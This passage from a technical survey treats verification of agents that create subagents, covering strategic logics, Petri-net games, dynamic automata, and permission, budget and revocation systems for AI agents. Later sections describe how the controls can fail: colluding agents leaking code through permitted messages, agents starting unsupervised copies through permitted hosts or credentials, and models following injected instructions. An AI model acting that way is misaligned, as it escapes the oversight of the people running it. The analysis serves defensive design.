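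Nested operators can describe reinforcements. The formula

⟨⟨4, 3⟩⟩X ⟨⟨4, 4⟩⟩X ⟨⟨4, 5⟩⟩X ¬captured

means that four defenders can hold the fortress for three days while the number of attackers rises from three to five. It is true, but it would be false with six attackers on the third day.

Both sides have the same actions in this model, so an attacker could choose to defend an entrance. The model still gives the right answers because defending an entrance never helps the attackers.

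### Moving the quantifiers inward

The model-checking algorithm works only on formulas in normal form, in which each quantifier stands directly before the operator that uses its variable. De Masellis and Goranko show how to convert any formula into this form with at most a linear increase in length. For example,

∃y₁⟨⟨3, 2⟩⟩X ⟨⟨y₁, 6⟩⟩G ¬captured

becomes

⟨⟨3, 2⟩⟩X ∃y₁⟨⟨y₁, 6⟩⟩G ¬captured.

The first formula requires a single number y₁ that is large enough whatever happens on the first day. The second lets y₁ depend on the state after that day. The two are equivalent if the model has finitely many states, because one can take the largest number needed in any of them and let surplus defenders idle. In an infinite model, the numbers needed may have no maximum.

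Some quantifiers can be eliminated. "For every number of controllable agents" includes zero, the hardest case, so ∀y₁⟨⟨y₁, N⟩⟩ψ becomes ⟨⟨0, N⟩⟩ψ, with y₁ also replaced by 0 inside ψ. Likewise, "for some number of opponents" becomes zero opponents. The only remaining patterns are ∃y₁, ∀y₂, ∀y₂∃y₁ and ∃y₁∀y₂.

### One step of the algorithm

The scheduler from the earlier example handles up to eight jobs per step if it serves and none if it pauses. In a homogeneous system, all agents have the actions "serve" and "submit", and pausing means idling. The guard for moving from "ok" to "overflow" is

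x_submit > 8 · x_serve.

With one serving scheduler, more than eight submissions therefore cause an overflow. If nobody serves, one is enough.

To check ⟨⟨1, N⟩⟩G ¬overflow, the algorithm starts with the set {ok}, as for ATL. It then has to find out whether one controllable agent can keep the system in this set for another step. ATL's algorithm would look this up in the transition table. Here the algorithm constructs an arithmetic formula, in which k₁, k₂ and k₀ are the numbers of controllable agents that serve, submit and idle, and ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₀ are the corresponding numbers of uncontrollable agents:

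∃k₁ ∃k₂ ∃k₀ [k₁ + k₂ + k₀ = 1 ∧ ∀ℓ₁ ∀ℓ₂ ∀ℓ₀ (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₀ = N → k₂ + ℓ₂ ≤ 8(k₁ + ℓ₁))].

If the scheduler serves, then k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0. In the worst case, all N workers submit, which gives the condition N ≤ 8. The scheduler cannot do better by idling or submitting a job itself, so the formula is true exactly when N ≤ 8. In that case {ok} does not change, and the algorithm stops and returns "true". For nine or more workers, the set becomes empty and the algorithm returns "false".

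For quantified specifications, the algorithm puts the quantifiers in front of the arithmetic formula. With C schedulers instead of one, the condition becomes N ≤ 8C. So ∀y₂∃y₁⟨⟨y₁, y₂⟩⟩G ¬overflow is true, because an engineer who knows the number of workers can provide enough schedulers, such as three for 17 workers. But ∃y₁∀y₂⟨⟨y₁, y₂⟩⟩G ¬overflow is false, because no fixed number of schedulers is enough for every number of workers.

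### What the arithmetic costs

For a formula of length ℓ and a model with |S| states, the algorithm tests at most about ℓ · |S|² arithmetic formulas. The model does not grow with the number of agents. Numbers in guards are written in binary, so a limit of a million jobs takes little more space than a limit of eight.

Deciding the arithmetic formulas takes the most computation, and its difficulty depends on how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. Each alternation is a switch between looking for one choice that works and checking that all choices work. The table gives upper bounds, except in the last row, where De Masellis and Goranko report completeness.

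| Specifications allowed | Any number of actions | Fixed number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| All | exponential time, 3 alternations | polynomial time, 3 alternations |
| Without ∃y₁∀y₂ | exponential time, 2 alternations | polynomial time, 2 alternations |
| Without ∀y₂ | exponential time, 1 alternation | polynomial time, 1 alternation |
| Number of agents on one side fixed or bounded | NP-complete | P-complete |

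"NP-complete" seems imprecise when only the controllable side is bounded. The arithmetic formulas then contain only "for all" quantifiers, which suggests co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to verify.

### Who sets the number of agents

De Masellis and Goranko write that the numbers of controllable and uncontrollable agents may both vary at every transition, unlike in parameterised systems, where the number is constant within a run. The semantics of their operator is more restrictive. In ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩G φ, the strategy distributes exactly C agents among the actions in every state, and the opponents distribute exactly N agents in every round, so the number of active agents can vary only because some may idle.

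The formula therefore sets both numbers, which aren't stored in the states and stay the same until another operator replaces them. In the three-day fortress formula, the fifth attacker arrives on the third day because the formula contains a 5 there, whatever anyone did on the first two days. In the lecture slides *Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, Goranko (2024) also uses the idle action to explain how agents join and leave.

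N applies to each round rather than to the whole run, like the limit b on the number of agents present in an open system. The guarantee against eight workers therefore also covers a system that keeps replacing its workers, as long as it never has more than eight at once.

If ∀y₂⟨⟨C, y₂⟩⟩ψ is true in a finite model, a single strategy works against every number of opponents. The argument is the same as for parameterised systems whose workers can idle unnoticed. It does not apply to Eve in the games against an unknown number of opponents, because her opponents can't always behave as if there were fewer of them.

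The same strategy also works if the opponents keep multiplying during the run, although the paper does not discuss this case. A finite model has finitely many transitions, and each transition the opponents can cause requires only finitely many opponents. If N* is the largest number that any of these transitions requires, then N* opponents can produce every run that a growing population can, with some of them idling when necessary. Five defenders can therefore hold the fortress even if the attackers copy themselves forever. This holds for liveness as well as safety, unlike in the earlier service example, where the queue keeps growing and a finite homogeneous model can't represent it exactly.

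### When an action should create an agent

Many guarantees depend on a limit, and fixing the number of agents causes problems for them. The formula ⟨⟨1, 1⟩⟩G ¬overflow is true for one scheduler and one worker. If the worker can create others, the real system can overflow in the fifth step, but the formula does not cover a second worker. Adding a "create" action to the model does not solve this by itself, because it can change the state but not the number of agents N.

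Coalitions have the same problem. With the scheduler as the only opponent, ⟨⟨1, 1⟩⟩F overflow is false, although one worker and its descendants can force an overflow. The formula ⟨⟨16, 1⟩⟩F overflow is correctly true for the whole family, but it makes all 16 workers available at once. ⟨⟨16, 1⟩⟩X overflow is therefore true at the start, when the real system has only one worker.

An engineer could write the growth into the formula, with operators for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 workers in successive steps:

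⟨⟨1, 1⟩⟩X ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩X ⟨⟨1, 4⟩⟩X ⟨⟨1, 8⟩⟩X ⟨⟨1, 16⟩⟩X ¬overflow.

This formula is false, which correctly shows the danger. But the workers in it multiply even if none of them chooses to create another, and it covers only five steps.

A better solution, also not from the paper, is to have the state record the number of workers. States w₁ to w₈ stand for one to eight workers, and w₉ stands for nine or more. In wₙ, with n ≤ 8, the guards count at most n uses of "create" and move the system to the corresponding larger state. In these states, a failure to serve can cause an overflow, but too many submissions can't. In w₉, more than eight submissions cause an overflow if one scheduler serves. The formula ⟨⟨1, N⟩⟩G ¬overflow is then false in w₁ for every N ≥ 9, as it should be.

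N now represents the potential workers, and the state determines how many of them can have an effect. The engineer must make N large enough, since eight potential workers could never submit nine jobs. If a supervising program prevents the system from entering w₉, the formula ∀y₂⟨⟨1, y₂⟩⟩G ¬overflow becomes true in w₁.

This is the reserve-player method with counts in place of named players. All numbers from nine upward are equally dangerous, so the model can treat them as a single state, "overflow", and needs only ten states in total. If the exact number always mattered, the model would need infinitely many states, which the algorithm cannot handle. Petri nets can keep such exact counts.

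### The price of treating all agents alike

Full copies with a common goal fit a homogeneous model well, at least at first, but the operator assumes coordination that even they may lack. The best deployment of four defenders withstands five attackers by sending two defenders to one entrance and two to another, so someone has to assign them. Exact copies with the same inputs would all go to the same entrance and could withstand only four attackers. Goranko's slides make the assumption of perfect coordination explicit and describe the system as a game between two "super-players".

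Subagents with different tasks or permissions fit less well. In the scheduler model, ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩G ¬overflow is true because one scheduler can handle the jobs of two workers. An engineer might also want to know whether one worker can prevent an overflow if the scheduler and the other worker are uncontrollable. In the real system it can't, because the scheduler may pause while the other worker submits a job. But this question also sets one agent against two, so it has the same formula, which is true in the model because every agent there, including the worker, can choose "serve".

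For the same reason, the modeler cannot set permissions for individual agents and can make an action unavailable in a state only for everyone. ATL-D, a logic Galimullin and colleagues designed for granting and revoking actions, can withdraw an action from a single agent, but its list of agents is fixed.

Formulas also can't express which agent created which. If agents a and b both create helpers, ⟨⟨3, N⟩⟩ can refer to any three controllable agents, but not specifically to a and its two descendants. A formula also can't give each subagent its own goal, because the agents on the controllable side all pursue the one goal after the operator, and the others can do anything.

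### Several types of agents

De Masellis and Goranko propose an extension with a finite number of agent types. Each agent belongs to one type, and each type has its own actions in every state. The operator would take the number of controllable agents and the number of uncontrollable agents of each type. They expect the normal form and the algorithm to carry over in a "rather straightforward" way, but give no proofs.

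Two types would solve the problem with the scheduler, because only schedulers could serve. Types could also represent permissions if every subagent had one of finitely many permission sets and kept it. If the descendants of a and those of b were separate types with separate actions, the guards could count each family's jobs, and a formula could put a's whole family in the coalition. But to refer to the descendants of each agent that might exist, a modeler would need a new type for each agent, and the number of types is fixed.

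With the extension, the formula would also continue to set the number of agents. To represent the creation of agents, the states would still have to record how many agents of each type exist, up to some limit.

In July 2024, Goranko still listed several types of agents, and several coalitions of controlled agents, as future work. Felli and colleagues describe an earlier framework, based on automata, that already lets any number of typed agents join and leave. Its procedure can verify strategic abilities for LTL goals by turning the question into a synthesis problem, which means constructing a strategy automatically.

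## Models in which creating an agent is an action

In a Petri net, a standard model of concurrent systems, a single step can add an agent, and the state records the exact number of agents, which has no upper limit. In the pi-calculus and dynamic input/output automata, a new agent can also have its own connections or identity. Three papers from 2026 on software for AI agents add rules about what an agent may pass on to the agents it creates.

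### Workers as tokens in a Petri net

A Petri net consists of places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which take tokens from some places and put tokens into others. A marking M gives the number of tokens in each place. If a transition t takes the tokens pre(t) and puts back the tokens post(t), it can fire whenever M contains pre(t), and the next marking is

M′ = M − pre(t) + post(t).

A transition may produce more tokens than it removes, so it can create agents. In the scheduler example, each worker is a token. The token is in the place "ready" when the worker can act and in the place "waiting" when the worker has submitted a job that the scheduler has not handled yet.

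| Transition | Takes | Puts back |
|---|---|---|
| create | 1 ready | 2 ready |
| submit | 1 ready | 1 waiting |
| serve | 1 waiting | 1 ready |

The net starts with one ready worker, and an overflow means that at least nine workers are waiting at once. Transitions fire one at a time, whereas all workers acted simultaneously in the original example. The answer is the same because in both versions an overflow is possible exactly when nine workers can exist.

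Whether a net can reach a marking with at least a given number of tokens in each place is called the coverability problem. The usual algorithm works backward from the unsafe markings. Let (r, w) stand for all markings with at least r ready and w waiting workers. The computation starts with (0, 9) and continues as follows:

1. It adds (1, 8), because the ready worker can submit a job.
2. It adds (2, 7) for the same reason.
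3. It adds (1, 7), because one ready worker can create a second, which leads to (2, 7). This covers everything in (1, 8) and (2, 7), so the algorithm can drop those two.
4. It repeats the last two steps and obtains (1, 6), (1, 5) and so on down to (1, 0).

The initial marking belongs to (1, 0), so an overflow is possible. With larger numbers of workers, the state space is infinite, but the algorithm still stops. Additional tokens never prevent a transition from firing, so any marking with more tokens than an unsafe one is also unsafe. Finitely many smallest markings are therefore enough to describe the unsafe set, and Dickson's lemma implies that such a set can't keep growing forever. So coverability is decidable for every Petri net, though deciding it can take exponential space.

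The net can also represent a supervising program that allows at most eight workers. The modeler adds a place "permits" with seven tokens and changes "create" so that it also uses up a permit. The total number of ready workers, waiting workers and permits starts at eight and no transition changes it, so nine workers can never wait at once.

Tokens in the same place are indistinguishable, so a net does not record who created whom. If the families of two original workers had separate places, the net would show how many descendants each worker has, with no limit on the number. But the number of places is fixed, like the number of agent types, so there can't be separate places for the family of every agent created later.

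### Games on Petri nets

Coverability concerns what can happen on some run, not what a player can force. The modeler has to turn the net into a game to find out whether a scheduler can prevent an overflow by choosing when to serve. *Solving Parity Games on Integer Vectors* (Abdulla, Mayr and colleagues, 2013) studies games on vector addition systems with states, which are essentially equivalent to Petri nets. Such a system is a finite graph whose transitions can add to or subtract from counters, but no counter may fall below zero. In each state, one of two players chooses the next transition.

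No algorithm can decide who wins these games in general, even with two counters and a simple safety goal. In the usual proof, one player simulates a program with two counters. A Petri net can't test whether a counter is zero, but if the player falsely claims that it is, the opponent can subtract one from the counter and win.

If only one player may change the counters, the opponent can't make this test. Abdulla and colleagues prove that an algorithm can then decide who wins, even for goals that require something to happen infinitely often. It can also compute the smallest counter values that let the player who changes them win.

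The scheduler example can satisfy this restriction because the scheduler's choice between "serve" and "pause" changes only the state of the graph, and the workers' side then updates the counters. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the workers, acting as one player, can force an overflow. If the scheduler could also create more schedulers or stop workers, both sides would change the counters and the result would no longer apply.

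In *Petri Games*, Finkbeiner and Olderog (2014) treat each token as a separate player. Every place belongs either to the system or to the environment, and a token plays for the side that owns its current place. The system players must avoid certain bad places. A player knows only its own past until it takes part in a transition with another player, and then each learns the other's entire history. In one example, a burglar breaks into one of two locations, and the alarms at both must report the right one. The alarm that detects the burglar must synchronize with the second alarm before reporting, because the second alarm can't otherwise learn where the break-in happened.

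When a transition turns one token into two, both carry the history of the original. This models a full copy better than a subagent that starts with a clean context. Creating players also complicates the use of a strategy. Finkbeiner and Olderog show that a strategy for all the players can be split into a separate program for each player if every transition puts back as many tokens as it takes. A transition that creates a player violates this condition, so their theorem does not apply.

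Deciding whether the system players can win is EXPTIME-complete if the net limits the number of tokens and there is one environment player. Without a limit on tokens, the problem is undecidable, although an algorithm can still decide whether the net can reach a given marking. *Synthesis in Distributed Environments* (2017) proves that the problem is also EXPTIME-complete for one system player and a bounded number of environment players.

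The synthesis problem can be undecidable even when the number of players is limited. According to *(Un)Decidability Bounds of the Synthesis Problem for Petri Games* (2023), it is decidable for up to four players if the safety condition concerns the global state, but undecidable for six if the condition is local. *Global Winning Conditions in Synthesis of Distributed Systems with Causal Memory* (2021) shows that the problem is undecidable with three players if two system players must avoid bad markings until they reach a good one.

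These Petri games cover strategic ability, because solving one means deciding whether one side has a winning strategy. However, the model fixes the two sides and the goal, so each game expresses only one such question, while an ATL formula can refer to several coalitions and nest claims about them.

### Process creation in the pi-calculus

The pi-calculus is a formal language for processes that communicate over named channels. A message can contain the name of another channel, which the recipient can then use. The operator "!" in !P can create any number of copies of the process P, as Attie and Lynch explain in *Dynamic Input/Output Automata* (2016).

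A worker process W can be created on request. In the notation below, "|" means that processes run side by side, c̄.Q sends a signal on channel c and continues as Q, and c.W waits for this signal and then continues as W:

c̄.Q | !c.W → Q | W | !c.W.

The process on the left has continued as Q, a new worker W exists, and !c.W can still create more. The signal could also contain the name of a reply channel, so that the worker can report to its creator.

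Researchers use the pi-calculus mainly to prove that two processes behave equivalently and that one can replace the other inside any larger system. The standard theory has no operator for what a process can guarantee regardless of what the other processes do. No algorithm can decide safety for all pi-calculus systems, because the pi-calculus can simulate any computer program.

### Dynamic input/output automata

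Attie and Lynch describe agents as automata with inputs, outputs and internal actions. An automaton's signature, the set of actions it can take part in, may change with its state. This can represent, for example, an agent that gains or loses access to a tool.

The state of the whole system is a configuration ⟨A, S⟩. A is the finite set of identifiers of the automata that exist at the moment, and S gives the current state of each. For every action a, the system also specifies a set φ of automata to create, which may depend on the global state. The creation rule allows a step from ⟨A, S⟩ to ⟨A′, S′⟩ under the following conditions:

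1. The action a is in the current signature of at least one automaton in A.
2. The automata in φ join those in A. If one of them already exists, it is not created again.
3. Each new automaton begins in one of its start states.
4. Each existing automaton that has a in its signature makes a transition for a, and all others keep their states.
5. Any automaton whose signature is now empty disappears.

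In the scheduler example, let A = {s, w₁}, and suppose w₁ takes the action "create" with φ = {w₂}. The next configuration contains s, w₁ and w₂, and w₂ can take part in later actions. To describe a system with at most eight workers, the modeler makes φ empty whenever eight workers exist.

An automaton can stop only by moving to a state with an empty signature. Another automaton can send it a request to stop but can't remove it directly, so a modeler who wants a parent to be able to stop its subagents has to design every subagent to stop on request.

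Every automaton has a unique identifier, even if others can't distinguish it from a copy. Attie and Lynch give the example of a malicious computer that replicates visiting agents. A new automaton must begin in a start state, so a copy can have its original's memory only if one of its start states contains that memory.

The framework can also treat a whole configuration as a single automaton at a higher level. Anything created inside that automaton remains part of it, so a modeler can represent an agent and all its descendants as one component. Attie and Lynch note that older models could imitate creation by listing all automata in advance and "awakening" them later, much like reserve players. They argue that this approach makes it difficult to represent changes of location and the creation of whole subsystems naturally.

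The main theorems concern traces, which record a system's visible actions and the changes in its visible signature. If every trace of automaton A is also a trace of B, then replacing B with A in a system of automata running in parallel adds no new traces. For example, if the original system never produces the visible action "overflow", the new one doesn't either.

This can fail when other automata create A or B during the run. Suppose a service creates B only for approved requests, while a replacement service creates the more restricted A for every request. Although A does nothing that B could not do, it now acts in situations where B would not have been created. Attie and Lynch therefore require, among other conditions, that the creation of an automaton correspond suitably to the visible events that precede it.

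In their example, a client creates a travel agent to search databases for a flight. The original agent can visit the databases in any order. A replacement that uses a heuristic to choose its next database has fewer possible traces, and the theorem implies that swapping it in adds no new traces to the whole system.

These results support safety proofs for systems of any size, but they do not provide an automatic decision procedure. Attie and Lynch leave liveness to future work, and their framework has no operator for strategic ability.

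### Permissions and budgets in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that runs AI agents and applies limits whenever one agent creates another. The program is written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the paper's theorems concern checks in the code that runs.

Each agent has a grant, which records its permissions, such as which directories it may change, which network hosts it may contact and whether it may create agents. To create a child, an agent requests a grant for it. L3M checks the request against the parent's grant and refuses all of it if any part exceeds what the parent may pass on. An agent can never extend its own grant. L3M also supports a form of copying called forking, which starts a new agent with the original's conversation up to a chosen point. The fork receives no more permissions than the original.

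Suppose the root agent may read a project, push changes to one server and fetch pages from one website. It creates child A with permission to read and fetch, and child B with permission to read and push. If A tries to create a child that may push, L3M blocks the creation, even though the root has that permission.

The rule extends to all generations by induction. The root's grant is within the root's limits. If an agent's grant is within those limits and its child receives no more than the agent has, then the child's grant is within them too. The proof does not depend on the number of agents, so it applies to a tree of any size.

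The theorem's actual limit is slightly wider, because a parent can also give its child access to its own branches and mail, which the parent's stored grant does not list. If we count these as one extra permission per ancestor, the root's three permissions give a limit of four for a child and five for a grandchild. Eisenach and colleagues give a formal counterexample to the simpler claim that every descendant stays within the root's stored grant.

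A grandchild can also have a permission that its parent lacks, because the root may extend the grandchild's grant directly. By the theorem, the root's grant and the additions from the grandchild's ancestors still limit the grandchild's permissions. The theorem no longer applies once a human extends a descendant's grant, because nothing limits what a human may give.

Budgets follow a similar rule. A parent lends its child some of its own "fuel", measured in calls to the language model, and can't lend more than it has left. In the example, the root starts with 100 calls, and A creates two children, A₁ and A₂.

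| Agent | Receives | Lends | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100 | 40 to A, 30 to B | 30 |
| A | 40 | 15 to A₁, 20 to A₂ | 5 |
| B | 30 | – | 30 |
| A₁ | 15 | – | 15 |
| A₂ | 20 | – | 20 |

The induction now starts with the agents that have no children. A₁ and A₂ can't make more calls than they received. A kept 5 calls, so it and its children can make at most 5 + 15 + 20 = 40. The whole tree can make at most 30 + 40 + 30 = 100. No more than 100 agents can ever call the model, however they divide the budget.

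The last step assumes that no agent returns its loan. Eisenach and colleagues prove that, for one batch of loans, the children's limits plus what the parent has left never exceed the parent's limit. But when L3M retires a child, the loan returns to the parent. If A₂ uses 12 of its 20 calls and then retires, the total stays within 100 only if at most eight calls become available again. A proof for whole runs would need an additional invariant about returns and later loans. L3M also lets users omit the fuel limit.

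The permission theorem covers every record of grants that the agents themselves can produce. However, Eisenach and colleagues prove properties of individual checks, but not that a whole session is safe. Their guarantees also rely on the operating system, the compiler and other software that the proofs don't cover.

The restrictions reduce what agents can accomplish. On 37 programming tasks with up to three attempts each, the success rate was 41.7% when agents could use a command shell without review and 27.0% when they had only tools whose effects L3M could undo or limit in advance. Claude Code, an unrestricted agent program running the same model, reached 59.5%. Eisenach and colleagues attribute part of this difference to L3M's lack of tuning.

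### A risk budget for the whole tree

Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proposes a budget for the probability of a catastrophe defined by the system's designer, because a limit on model calls applies equally to an agent that drafts code and one that deploys it. Agents can create others freely in a sandbox, where outside controls make this catastrophe impossible. They use the budget only when they receive permission for an action that could cause it.

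Let δ be the total budget. Before approving the i-th such action, a supervising program assigns it an allowance aᵢ. This allowance must be at least the probability, given everything known at that point, that the action causes the catastrophe. The program keeps the sum of all allowances at or below δ. The probability that at least one of the actions causes the catastrophe is then at most δ.

The proof adds the individual probabilities, so the agents' failures don't have to be independent. With δ = 1%, for instance, the program could approve two actions with allowances of 0.4% and 0.6%, even if the same bug could make both fail.

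Parents can also pass part of the risk budget to their children. The amount an agent uses plus the amount it gives its children may not exceed what it received, which is essentially L3M's rule for fuel. Deducting from the budget for actions instead of for new agents leaves more room for exploration. If an agent creates 20 candidates and approves two with an allowance of 0.1% each, it uses 0.2% of the budget. Deducting the same allowance for every candidate at creation would use 2%.

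The budget limits the real risk only if the allowances are correct. Wang considers a set of candidate actions, half of which are harmless and half of which cause harm with probability 2r. Estimating the risk of each action as r is correct on average, but if the parent agent selects only dangerous actions, the risk of each approved action is twice its allowance. With r = 1%, five such actions would use up a budget of 5%, but if they failed independently, the probability that at least one caused harm would be about 9.6%.

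Wang also examines a simplified model without a total budget. Each agent with authority creates m candidates on average, and each candidate independently receives authority with probability s, so an agent has m · s children with authority on average. The risk changes sharply when this number reaches one. The table is calculated for the case where each agent with authority causes the catastrophe with probability 0.1% and the number of its children with authority follows a Poisson distribution.

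| Average number of children with authority | Probability of catastrophe in the whole tree |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.2% |
| 1 | about 4.4% |
| 2 | about 80% |

If each agent has an average of two children with authority, the line of agents with authority continues forever in about 80% of cases, and harm is then certain to happen eventually. Making each agent safer doesn't remove this risk unless each agent's probability of causing harm falls to zero. Agents can still explore broadly at low risk. If each agent creates ten candidates and gives authority to 5% of them, it has only 0.5 children with authority on average.

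### Revocation in DelegateGuard

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor outside the language model that checks every transfer of data. A grant specifies the purpose of a task, the kinds of data involved, and the permitted operations and destinations. A child's grant must stay within its parent's, and the child's remaining delegation depth must be strictly smaller. A root with depth three can therefore have at most three generations of descendants, but the depth limit does not restrict the number of children per agent.

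The monitor allows a transfer only if the agent's grant and all the grants from which it derives are still active. If the monitor revokes a grant, all grants derived from it also become invalid, so a subagent that wakes up late cannot continue a task the user has already cancelled. The safety proof is again an induction, this time over the events of a run.

In 45 test runs with malicious instructions, one language model proposed the attacker's action 42 times and another 44 times. These actions were outside the grant, and the monitor blocked all of them. In separate multi-turn conversations, the monitor reduced the leakage rate from 84% to 20%.

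### What permitted agents can do together

The permission bound supports one kind of claim about an agent and all its descendants, a group that no fixed coalition in ATL can represent in general. If an outcome requires a permission that is in neither the root's grant nor its ancestors' additions, no number of descendants can bring it about unless someone outside the tree does it for them or the software fails to enforce the bound.

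The bound does not show what the group can achieve by combining its members' permitted actions. In the scheduler example, every worker may submit one job per step, so nine workers can cause an overflow without any of them exceeding its permissions. A budget doesn't necessarily prevent this. If each job uses one model call, a budget of 100 calls limits the workers to 100 jobs over the whole run, but they can still submit nine at once. A budget of eight calls would prevent the overflow but also end the work after eight jobs. The right limit here is on the number of workers that exist at the same time, as in the Petri net with permits.

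Information can also pass between agents with different permissions. Eisenach and colleagues describe a private agent that can read confidential source code but has no network access, and a researcher that can access the network but not the code. If the private agent may send messages to the researcher, together they can leak part of the code.

The researcher can't reveal more about the code than it receives. If the private agent's messages always have a total length of k bytes and no other channel exists, the leak is at most 8k bits. A total of 100 bytes could leak 800 bits, enough for three 256-bit encryption keys. The timing and number of messages could reveal more. L3M does not yet enforce a limit on the total length.

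Tran-Truong and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent has permission to send data to a destination that outsiders can observe, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak there. They conclude that permissions must be combined with checks on what agents send.

The proofs for the three systems don't cover strategic ability. An engineer can prove that every descendant stays within its grant, but would need a separate game model to find out whether a group of descendants can force an overflow against a scheduler, or complete its task if other agents obstruct it.

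### Copies started outside the supervising program

The induction over a tree covers only agents created through the supervising program. If an agent starts a copy on another machine without using this program, the copy has no recorded parent and no grant for the program to check. Eisenach and colleagues explicitly exclude programs outside L3M that write to its data. They also exclude the unrestricted command shell from their confinement argument.

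An agent can sometimes start such a copy through a permitted action. L3M can limit which network hosts an agent may contact, but it does not control what happens on those hosts. If one of them runs code on request, an agent could use it to start another agent with the host's permissions. An agent that may read a password or key and send data elsewhere can also make that credential available to a copy that L3M does not supervise.

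Wang's method could treat starting an outside copy as an action that uses up the risk budget. The allowance would then have to cover all the harm the copy and its descendants might cause for as long as they run. That harm would be difficult to estimate in advance, and the supervising program could no longer stop the copies by withholding further allowances. DelegateGuard has a similar limit, since revoking a grant stops only the actions its monitor handles.
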